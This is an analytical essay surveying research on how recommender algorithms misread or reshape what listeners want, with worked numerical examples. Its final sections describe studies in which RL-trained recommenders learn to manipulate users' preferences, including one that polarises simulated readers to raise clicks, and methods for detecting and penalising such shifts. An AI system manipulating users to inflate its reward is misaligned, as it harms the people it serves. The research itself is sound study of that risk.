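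The full-information test works worst when the content changes the person judging it. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants his former self to follow him, but the former self has good reason to refuse. The version of Railton's theory that Shemmer finds most defensible allows only advice whose justification the actual person, or someone she reasonably trusts, could in principle accept. But he thinks the resulting notion of well-being no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by the term.

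A recommender can produce the same situation slowly. Suppose Joan had no interest in politics until an app spent six months recommending political shouting matches, and now she would choose them even with full knowledge of what they contain and how they affect her. The feed matches her informed preference, so its divergence is zero, even though the feed created that preference.

One response is to ask what Joan wants to want. Brown uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between ordinary desires and the desires that people reflectively endorse, and thinks recommenders often frustrate the second kind. But he also accepts that some preferences form only when somebody asks about them, and that people learn who they are partly from others' recommendations. A friend who takes Joan to the opera also shapes her taste, so a taste isn't suspect merely because it came from a recommendation. A better test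 is whether she would keep the taste after learning where it came from, although a deep enough attachment would pass however it arose.

It is probably safest for a researcher to measure Joan's preferences before and after the six months and report both. If the feed does badly by both sets of preferences, the criticism holds. If it does badly only by her earlier preferences, further measurement can't settle which set should count.

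### Fellini, Spielberg and unchosen listening

Listeners can lose out even when their tastes stay the same. In Miller's *Unchosen Listening*, a viewer has watched and liked one film by Fellini and one by Spielberg. She then watches more Spielberg, either by her own choice or because an algorithm directs her to it. She enjoys those films, grows fonder of Spielberg, and never finds out whether she would have preferred Fellini. Miller argues that people correct a choice that leaves them dissatisfied but seldom notice one that leaves them only fairly satisfied.

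Some invented numbers show how a sensible recommender could do this. Say the viewer reliably rates Spielberg films 7 out of 10. There is one chance in four that she would rate the rest of Fellini's films 9, and three in four that she would rate them 5. The expected rating of one more Fellini film is

$$0.25 \times 9 + 0.75 \times 5 = 6,$$

so a system that picks the best film each night never offers it. But if that one film reveals her taste, and she does turn out to love Fellini, she gains 2 points on every later film. The expected gain is 0.5 points per film, which repays the 1-point cost of the trial after only two. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports a theoretical model in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* with a similar result, in which a little randomness tends to improve long-term satisfaction.

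Missing out on better films is the first of five harms that Miller attributes to choosing the speech one hears. People who pick speakers they agree with may never meet the evidence against their mistakes, and may hear nothing on subjects they will have to vote on. They also have fewer of the accidental encounters that lead to new ideas. One of her examples is the QR code, which was inspired by a Go board. Because people choose speech based on who they already are, it seldom prompts them to reconsider their goals, and they can end up governed by their past selves. Finally, they become less tolerant of opponents they rarely hear, which matters most in a democracy, where each side has power over the other.

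Miller thinks courts should usually defer to listeners' choices, and she doesn't propose forcing anyone to listen. She mainly defends the brief exposure to an unwanted message before someone looks away. Her argument depends on her stated assumption that people who choose the speech they hear will mostly choose what is familiar and agreeable.

Only some of these harms would show up as divergence. A fully informed viewer would want the better films and would probably want to lose her false beliefs. But much of the benefit of tolerance and innovation goes to other people. Joan could understand all of Miller's reasons and still prefer never to hear from the other party. A feed that followed her informed preference exactly would then still do the harm Miller describes.

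### Stand-ins for informed preference

Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so researchers measure substitutes they hope are close to it. Each of the usual ones has its own bias.

| Stand-in | How it errs |
|---|---|
| Survey before viewing | The listener judges from a headline or thumbnail and may give the answer that sounds respectable. |
| Survey after viewing | It covers only what the feed showed, and the item may have changed the standard she judges it by. |
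| Questions about an ideal feed | Aspirations cost nothing to state, and she can't ask for what she has never heard of. |
| Choice after sampling | A short trial favours content with quick appeal, while a long one gives habits time to form. |
| Willingness to pay | The answer depends on income and on what people are used to getting free, and it is often hypothetical. |
| Self-curated feed | She can use only the items on offer and has to recognise which of them are any good. |

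Replacing clicks with answers to questions would therefore exchange one set of errors for another. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, reject that substitution because people often can't explain their preferences. For example, they know that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how they decided. The paper recommends adding stated preferences to the behavioural record, along with signals such as search queries and the speed at which people interact. This seems right, but it leaves open how much weight each kind of evidence should get when they conflict.

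### Recommending by ideal preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues built recommenders around one of these stand-ins in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They asked 898 people to rate, on 100-point scales, how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's interest in the other 42.

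In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated those 42 articles. Each then received one of the remaining ten as a recommendation, either the article the models predicted they actually wanted most, the one the models predicted they ideally wanted most, or a random one. Participants said whether they would choose to read it, then read it regardless of their answer. Both tailored recommendations beat the random one on every measure. The two tailored recommendations would have been the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom they differed.

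| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked more on articles recommended by a model of their actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but by almost every other measure they valued articles recommended by a model of their ideal preferences more highly. A system trained on clicks would have learned to recommend the first kind. In this sample, the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal-finance tips.

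The result is indirect evidence about informed preference, because both ratings are stated preferences and the people who gave them had seen only a post about each article. "How much would you ideally want to read this?" is also close in meaning to "Did reading this make you better off?", so part of the effect may come from measuring the same attitude twice. The extra 35 cents a month was hypothetical, and almost half the people in the pilot study would have paid nothing.

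The comparison also favoured ideal preferences because the researchers chose ten articles with large gaps between the two ratings. When they simulated the recommendations on the training data, the ideal recommendations lost 4.4 points on the actual scale and gained 14.8 on the ideal scale. Compared with a model that targeted actual preferences more sharply, they might have lost more clicks and enjoyment. Since each person read only one article, the experiment can't show whether someone would still be grateful after a month of personal-finance tips.

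### The Maryland study

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked related questions about whole feeds. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 at the University of Maryland and gave each of them one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, identified mainly by ratings from NewsGuard, which scores news outlets for reliability. But they didn't engage significantly more with those sources in the mock feed.

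The researchers counted people as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news despite giving that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap. The threshold is lenient if it applies to each type of post separately, since ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each. The study was about how people explain such gaps, so the researchers excluded the four people without one, and the final sample was 20. The study therefore provides little evidence of how common these gaps are.

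In the interviews, each participant chose one of three invented young people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, is high when two rankings put the same items near the top. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed less than randomly generated feeds did (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, Cohen's d = −0.669). Participants therefore seem to have avoided the most popular posts, since ignoring popularity would have produced about as much overlap as chance.

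Their feeds put more trustworthy sources at the top and mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did. This is weak evidence against Miller's assumption that people who choose for themselves will choose the familiar, because the participants were choosing for somebody else. The researchers used invented people to reduce the temptation to look virtuous, which is reasonable, but many people would choose a more balanced feed for a stranger than for themselves. The participants resemble Railton's informed adviser, except that they had only a short profile to go on.

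Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would about keeping people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. Their case is more worrying for self-curation, because they had a clear stated preference and enough time but still couldn't pick items that fitted it.

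### Choosing after a trial

Letting people try the alternatives avoids some of this, because they don't have to describe what they want. Boston University's *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short* recounts an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users spent more time with their families and reported feeling better, and many stayed away after the payments stopped. The article infers that many had been using Facebook out of habit. That is plausible, but four weeks is also long enough to form a habit of not using it. The users also chose only between Facebook and no Facebook, so the experiment doesn't show which feed they would have wanted.

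*Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tests whether a choice of recommenders makes people better off. The experiment first elicits people's preferences, then has them choose with the help of personalised algorithms. People picked options with a higher expected value when an algorithm served only their interests. Because the preferences are recorded before any algorithm intervenes, they provide a standard for judging the later choices, which an ordinary platform's logs do not. This standard suits options that people can evaluate from a description, but a preference elicited in advance would reveal very little about whether Joan would like a band she has never heard.

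## When engagement misreads what listeners want

The company behind Joan's app can serve her badly if it knows her only through its logs, even if it sincerely wants to please her and has no interest in advertising money.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that optimizes for engagement to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host concludes that he loves them and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or he may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right.

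### Two selves and one feed

The paper divides a listener into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, which it calls system 1 and system 2. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the listener goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and the paper counts only this self's preferences as the listener's own.

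| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar v$ | Value | What an item is worth, on average, to the deliberate self while it is still interested |
| $q$ | Span | The probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more |
| $p$ | Moreishness | The probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self |
| $W$ | Outside option | What the deliberate self would gain by spending the time of one item elsewhere |

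A session has two parts. The deliberate self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Once it has had enough, it can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self, which takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average. Those items are worth nothing to it, and each costs $W$. Expected session length $T$ and expected utility $S$ are therefore

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

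If the second expression is negative, the listener stays away, and both quantities are zero. The platform observes $T$ but never $S$. If $p$ is zero and the content is worth her time, a longer span makes the session longer and the listener happier, so maximising session length is sensible.

In an invented example, an item is worth 1.5 to Joan, her time is worth 1 elsewhere, and $q$ is 0.9. The part of the session she wants lasts ten items on average and gives her $10 \times 0.5 = 5$. The company then tests clips that are equally good but more likely to draw her into the next one, so only $p$ changes.

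| $p$ | Items per session | Joan's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra item lowers Joan's utility by 1. The company sees four improvements in a row and then loses her altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". She leaves because at a moreishness of 0.85, the unwanted part of the session would average 5.7 items and take away more than the 5 she gains. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that makes sessions longest always leaves the listener with a utility of zero.

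Joan leaves at the right moment only because, in the model, she forecasts her own lapses correctly. Real people are worse at this. In a study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, cited in *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), social-media users underpredicted their own future use. The same study attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. If Joan believed $p$ was 0.5 when it was 0.85, she would keep opening the app and lose about 0.7 per visit.

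In this model, the company often couldn't work out what was happening by studying session lengths more closely. The formula for $E[T]$ can be written as $1/(1-q) + 1/(1-p) - 1$, which stays the same if $p$ and $q$ swap values. Suppose items are worth 4 on two apps. The first has $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.75$, and the second has these values reversed. Joan watches 13 items on average on either app, with the same mix of short and long sessions, but her utility is 27 on the first and 3 on the second.

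A ranker trained on such logs also learns from the unwanted items. At $p = 0.8$, four of every fourteen items in Joan's history come from the part of the session she didn't want, and the logs don't distinguish them from the other ten. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) claims more broadly that behavioural data, especially in high-volume settings, over-represent fast emotional reactions, so algorithms learn these reactions rather than reflective behaviour.

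### Which changes help the listener

Clips that are hard to stop watching may also be more fun, so more moreishness isn't always worse. Suppose each item's value is $1.5 + 0.4p$ instead of a constant 1.5. Joan's utility now rises with session length at first, from 5 to a peak of 6 at $p = 0.5$, where sessions average 11 items. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but her utility falls, reaching zero at a $p$ of about 0.90, where sessions average 18.6 items.

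Suppose the kind of content that maximises engagement gives listeners less utility than the best kind a platform could offer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximising content must then either be more moreish than the best kind, or have a longer span and a lower value per item.

If the engaging content isn't more moreish than the best content, its longer sessions can come only from a longer span. If its value per item were also at least as high, then by the formula for $E[S]$ its utility would be at least as high too, which contradicts the starting assumption. So its value per item must be lower.

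A session can be longer and less valuable without any loss of self-control. Suppose Joan wants to fix a tap. A good tutorial in two short videos, each worth 6 to her, gives her $2 \times 5 = 10$ after subtracting 1 per video. The same instructions spread over ten videos worth 1.5 each give her only 5. With $p$ at zero, she deliberately watches all ten because she still needs the answer, so her session is five times as long but does her half as much good.

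A companion result says when engagement can be trusted. If moreishness never exceeds some small $\alpha$, and the value of every kind of content lies within $\beta$ of a common figure $v_0$, then a platform that maximises engagement costs its listeners at most

$$2\beta\,E[T_S] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $T_S$ is session length under the best content. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.02$, $v_0 = 1.5$ and sessions of ten items, the loss is at most 0.48, on a utility of around 5. That is a respectable defence of engagement for the right sort of content, though the requirement that everything be about equally valuable is a strong one. A feed that mixes friends' wedding photographs with strangers' quarrels is unlikely to meet it.

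### Evidence from outside the session

The company can't observe $p$ or $\bar v$, but it can get clues by changing the app. If it adds a reminder to take a break and many people leave at once, they had probably been staying on impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Another warning sign is that fewer people open the app while those who do stay longer. These inferences all depend on an assumption about how the change affects people, since someone might leave after a reminder because it annoyed her.

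The company could also ask people how they felt about a session, but comparing the answers for long and short sessions can mislead it. Suppose Joan has $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.75$. The paper's formula for expected utility at a given session length implies that once her sessions pass about six items, longer ones are better for her on average, because a long session is more likely to be one in which she stayed interested. The company might conclude that it should lengthen her sessions, but doing so by raising $p$ would make her worse off. It also needs to compare satisfaction between versions of the feed.

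The number of choices on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a screen of ten has a 65% chance that at least one does. More choices also give the deliberate self better options, so adding some can help the listener. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement tends to mean showing more options than is best for the listener, although they also construct a case in which it means showing fewer.

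Listeners might try to correct the feed themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models someone who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to accept what the service offers, but how long she then lets autoplay run depends on impulse. Suppose she plays ten songs on average after accepting the singer and five after accepting calm music. If she always accepted calm music but accepted the singer half the time, either offer would yield five songs on average. She has to turn the singer down more than half the time before the service gets more plays by offering calm music.

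A listener who refuses a song she enjoys, for example by skipping it, gives up some enjoyment now for a better queue later. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In the model, listeners who don't look that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's objective, and the foresight needed can be considerable. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing else, significantly reduces this requirement. But the listener's refusals also hide her real tastes from the company because, as Cen, Ilyas and colleagues point out, the preferences that strategic users reveal depend on the algorithm.

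### What speakers learn to supply

So far we have treated content as the company's choice, but speakers make it and adapt to what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models speakers who can gain engagement by improving their work or by using tricks such as clickbait headlines. Listeners like quality, dislike tricks, and skip anything that isn't worth their time. Gaining engagement through tricks takes less effort than gaining it through quality.

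Suppose an article is worth 1 to a reader before its writer adds any quality or tricks. Each unit of quality raises that value by 1, each unit of tricks lowers it by 1, and either raises engagement by 1. A writer competing for engagement keeps adding tricks until the article is only just worth reading. An article with no added quality will then contain one unit of tricks, and an article with two units of quality will contain three. The higher-quality article ranks higher, but the reader gains nothing from either. If the platform picked at random among articles worth reading, writers would have no reason to add quality or tricks, and the reader would gain 1.

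Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation. They also predict that better content will contain more tricks to gain engagement, and they find that pattern in a Twitter dataset. Average quality can fall when tricks become harder to use, because creators invest in quality partly to make readers put up with the tricks. Publishing a platform's metric makes tricks easier, so the researchers suggest that it may raise the average quality of what people consume. X's release of its weights might have that effect, but readers wouldn't necessarily benefit if the tricks increased as well.

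Experiments reviewed by Capozza and colleagues show that speakers respond to incentives to attract attention. When Berger (2026) offered German journalists money for attracting attention, they wrote more negative and emotional headlines. In a matched experiment, attention-grabbing headlines drew more readers, but those readers learned less. Balbuzanov and colleagues found that paying writers per click at a Kenyan news outlet led to less local news, more attention-grabbing political stories and less positive language.

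Robertson and colleagues found that each additional negative word in a headline raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. But when Chopra and colleagues built a news app that let people change how a story was presented, almost nobody asked for a more negative version, and by far the most popular choice was to remove the opinions. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't prove that anyone clicked against their own wishes, but they make it hard to infer a preference for negative news from clicks alone.

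*The distorting effects of producer strategies* (Stewart, Arechar and colleagues, 2024) shows how an outlet can make readers appear to have a preference they don't have. In the paper's model, an outlet that wants to spread false stories publishes more of them when readers are engaged, and switches to true ones when interest drops, to win readers back. Suppose a reader opens 60% of the outlet's stories on high-interest days and 20% on low-interest days, whether they are true or false. The outlet publishes eight false stories and two true ones on a high-interest day, and the reverse on a low-interest day. Over one day of each kind, she opens an average of 5.2 of the ten false stories and 2.8 of the ten true ones, so an analyst who saw only these totals would think she preferred false stories.

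The same thing can happen when an outlet has no wish to deceive. If it cares only about engagement but wrongly believes that readers prefer false stories, it publishes more of them when interest rises, and the resulting figures appear to confirm the belief. In the same model, though, outlets that seek engagement without assuming anything about readers' tastes end up with more engagement on true stories.

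Stewart and colleagues collected the 25 most recent articles from each of 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation sites, along with their Facebook engagement, and had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of the headlines. Articles with headlines rated more accurate drew more engagement on mainstream sites (an average standardised correlation of 0.13) but less on misinformation sites (−0.11). Yet in separate surveys of 511 members of the public and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites, people of every kind said they were more willing to click on and share headlines they thought accurate. Among the Twitter users, the standardised coefficients were 0.49 for clicking and 0.64 for sharing.

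This fits the model, but the study didn't observe any outlet changing its output in response to readers. The correlations on Facebook are small, and the survey recorded what people said they would click, which may be more respectable than what they actually click. Facebook's ranking also affected which articles had a chance to attract engagement. The study is good evidence against inferring readers' tastes from engagement, but weaker evidence that outlets' strategies explain the difference.

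### The case for counting engagement

Engagement is still some evidence of what listeners want. Listeners can close an app, and those who keep coming back give up something else to do so. When Joan opens the app, she shows that she expects a utility of at least zero. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that poor self-control accounts for less than a third of social-media use. Engagement data is also plentiful and available immediately, whereas surveys reach few people and take time.

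However, a return visit shows only that the listener prefers the feed to her alternatives, not that it is the best feed she could have had. A large platform can also make those alternatives worse. Capozza and colleagues describe a trap in which people join because everyone else has, even though they would prefer that the platform didn't exist.

The most detailed recent estimate of how much value recommendations add comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) used the viewing records of about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when they could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the sixth had been a paid contractor.

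Their model treats each day as a choice of one title or nothing. The utility of title $j$ to viewer $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}\cdot B_j + \sum_r \beta_{jr}\,\mathbf{1}\{j \in C_{irt}\} + \varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

Here $A_{it}$ is the viewer's current taste, estimated from what they have already watched, and $B_j$ describes the title in the same terms. The bonus $\beta_{jr}$ applies if the title appears in part $r$ of the home page, such as the large banner at the top, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is random noise. Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so it is hard to separate the effect of the recommendation from the viewer's taste. The researchers compared viewers whom the recommender represented similarly but who saw different titles, which happened partly because the system deliberately randomizes some recommendations.

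The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The researchers measured whether people who stopped watching a title switched to another or watched nothing, and these measurements had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's predictions. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one.

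| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method of the 2010s | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

Concentration is measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which is higher when a few titles account for most of the viewing. The current system gets people to watch more without, by this measure, concentrating their viewing on the same hits. The comparison with matrix factorisation may favour the current system, because the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. They think their estimates are probably too low overall, since people would come to trust a worse recommender less. Even with random recommendations, 84% of viewing would remain, because people can search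 for titles and continue series they have already started.

Zielnicki and colleagues also ask why someone who is recommended a title is so much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who isn't. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to the system picking people who already like similar titles, 6.8% to the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to its greater effect on the people the system picks. Moderately popular titles gain most from this last effect.

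Part of that 41.9% follows from the form of the model, so it is weaker evidence of good matching than it sounds. The model gives a title in a given position the same bonus for every viewer. If the bonus triples the odds of watching, a 1% chance of watching becomes about 3%, and a 10% chance becomes 25%. The viewer who started at 10% gains far more because she was keener to begin with, even though she is no more responsive to recommendations.

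The bonus also combines effects that matter differently to viewers. A recommendation may tell someone that a film exists, indicate that it would suit her, or catch her eye with a picture when she had meant to go to bed. All three raise viewing. In the two-selves model, better matching raises $\bar v$ or $q$ and a stronger pull raises $p$, and either could produce a 12% increase. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare. Capozza and colleagues cite the study as an example of measurement that helps consumers by improving matches, provided that engagement and welfare are strongly aligned, a condition the study doesn't test.

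It counts in Netflix's favour that the study measures whether someone watches anything on a given day, not for how long. A sixth episode at two in the morning therefore adds nothing to the total. The measure reflects Joan's decision to open the app more than the length of her session, and that decision is the more deliberate of the two. But the recommendations mostly influence her once she is looking at the home page, where a thumbnail can appeal to impulse before she has thought about it.

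Decisions to pay may be better evidence of what people want than engagement is. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, whose work Capozza and colleagues also review, studied which articles turned readers into subscribers when they reached a newspaper's paywall. Readers were highly willing to pay for coverage of subjects such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. Researchers at Netflix, which also depends on subscriptions, report that engagement and variety correlate strongly with whether customers stay. But renewals are imperfect evidence, because automatic billing keeps charging people who would have left if asked to renew.

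## How a recommender can change what listeners want

A company may misread Joan's clicks, but its recommender can also change her tastes, with or without an incentive to do so. Suppose a system shows her political clips because she is likely to click on them today, and after six months she has grown fond of politics as a side effect. Now suppose training has also rewarded the system for next month's clicks, and it shows her the clips because she will click more next month if she grows fond of politics. This second system has an incentive to change her tastes. Such an incentive exists whenever changing the listener would raise the number that training maximises, even if nobody intends it.

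### One click or five

Say an app has five chances to show Joan something, and it can fill them all with item A or all with item B. She clicks on A half the time in every round, so A brings 2.5 clicks on average. She clicks on B with a probability of only 0.3 at first, but seeing it once raises that probability to 0.8, so B brings

$$0.3 + 4 \times 0.8 = 3.5$$

clicks. A system that scores only the next click picks A, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. A system that scores all five rounds picks B.

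B gets more clicks even over just two rounds, 1.1 to 1.0. Systems trained for long-run reward, usually by reinforcement learning, often discount the future by multiplying a reward $t$ rounds away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Over five rounds, B comes out ahead whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.41, so a system could weight each round's clicks at less than half of the previous round's and still choose to change Joan.

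The short-sighted system can reach the same result by accident. If it shows B once while exploring, Joan's probability of clicking rises to 0.8, and from then on B is also the best choice for getting the next click. Her log now shows an enthusiastic viewer of B, but not whether the app discovered that taste or produced it.

The numbers also don't measure how good B is. B could be opera, which many people learn to love, or clips of strangers arguing.

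X's published ranker predicts reactions to the post it is about to show, so it is closer to the short-sighted kind. But *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards training recommenders for long-term engagement, with notable work by YouTube and Meta.

### Incentives hidden from the learner

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself has caused. A recommender can cause it by changing who uses the service, for example by driving moderate readers away, or by changing what each person is interested in, as with Joan and item B. The shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers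 brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts.

In their terminology, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *hidden* if the learning method would not pick up that behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. A system *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. If the company measures success by total clicks, an incentive to show Joan item B is present, but scoring the system only on the next click hides it.

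The paper's main finding is that a small change in training can reveal a hidden incentive. The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained agents on the current round's reward alone, so the agents should have defected. With ordinary training, they did.

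Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the outer loop copied those that had happened to cooperate because they were performing better. Even without an outer loop, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent mostly repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also being rewarded for having cooperated earlier, and it learned to associate cooperating with high reward.

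Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised the reader's interest in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60%, the recommender with the outer loop changed its readers more than an ordinary one with the same accuracy. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only how much the outer loop adds to it.

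Rotating the learners among copies of the environment removed the incentive in the game but not in the news simulation. The rotation was meant to prevent any learner from benefiting from its own earlier influence.

Companies also run outer loops when they test versions of a feed on live users and keep the one with better results. For example, a company might test two rankers that are both trained to predict the next click, one of which happens to overrate items like B. That ranker predicts less accurately at first, but over a five-round trial it gets 3.5 clicks per person while the other gets 2.5, so the company keeps it. An engineer who read the training code would see only next-click prediction.

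### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study user tampering, in which a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. They draw a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the listener's opinions, the opinions affect her later clicks, and the clicks produce reward. If a system can increase its reward by changing opinions in this way, user tampering is learnable, though the system may never learn it.

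They also define when a system exploits the possibility. The test compares the system's learned behaviour with what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two versions would recommend different things in any situation, the system exploits user tampering. In that other world, Joan's probability of clicking on B stays at 0.3, so B brings 1.5 clicks in five rounds and the far-sighted system picks A. In the actual world it picks B, so it exploits user tampering. The short-sighted system starts with A in both worlds.

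To test whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a reader a sequence of 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One simulated left-wing reader starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 probability of clicking on either of the other kinds. Each right-wing post she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing posts later, up to a probability of 0.75. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

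A Q-learning recommender trained on five such readers learned a three-stage strategy. With readers on the left, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify them. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing posts, after they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with readers on the right. It didn't try to shift the centrist, because doing so could not increase its reward. It also used the strategy on readers it had not been trained on.

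The recommender uses this order because an early post can affect more later clicks. A right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks from the left-wing reader than a left-wing post does. With twenty posts remaining, showing it still increases total expected clicks if it raises her probability of clicking on each later post by more than 0.015. With only two remaining, it would have to raise that probability by more than 0.15.

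A much cruder recommender, which chose at random for ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the learner came to polarise people in every retraining, even though a safer policy earned about as many clicks. The result is also mildly encouraging, since an operator who ruled out tampering in this simulation would have lost few clicks. But the simulation used five invented readers and a polarisation rule that the researchers supplied, so it is weak evidence of how much a real platform would gain from tampering.

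### Predicting the shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it, and then train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust. They represent a listener's preferences at time $t$ and the item she picks as lists of numbers, $u_t$ and $x_t$, and her engagement as the product $x_t^\top u_t$. To measure a shift, they value the same items by the preferences she would have had if she had changed only in some way they consider safe:

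$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

$D$ is large when a listener likes what she is getting only because the feed has changed her.

The two candidates for $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ are the listener's initial preferences and the preferences she would have developed with a feed of random items. The paper calls the second natural preference shifts. The penalised recommender is trained to maximise the sum of engagement and the value of its choices under both sets of preferences. The table gives the results from 1,000 simulation runs.

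| Value of the items chosen | Next-step training | Long-term training | Long-term training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement by pushing the simulated people's preferences into one region, where their choices were easier to predict. What they ended up with had no value by their original preferences. Next-step training pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift, but engagement was 30% lower than with long-term training and about 8% lower than with next-step training. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might disagree.

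A real company can't observe its listeners' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past feeds and choices alone, then used it in place of the simulated people. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst of them. It estimated one unpenalised system's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Such a model may therefore be good enough for comparing how much two feeds shift preferences, but not for showing that a feed is harmless.

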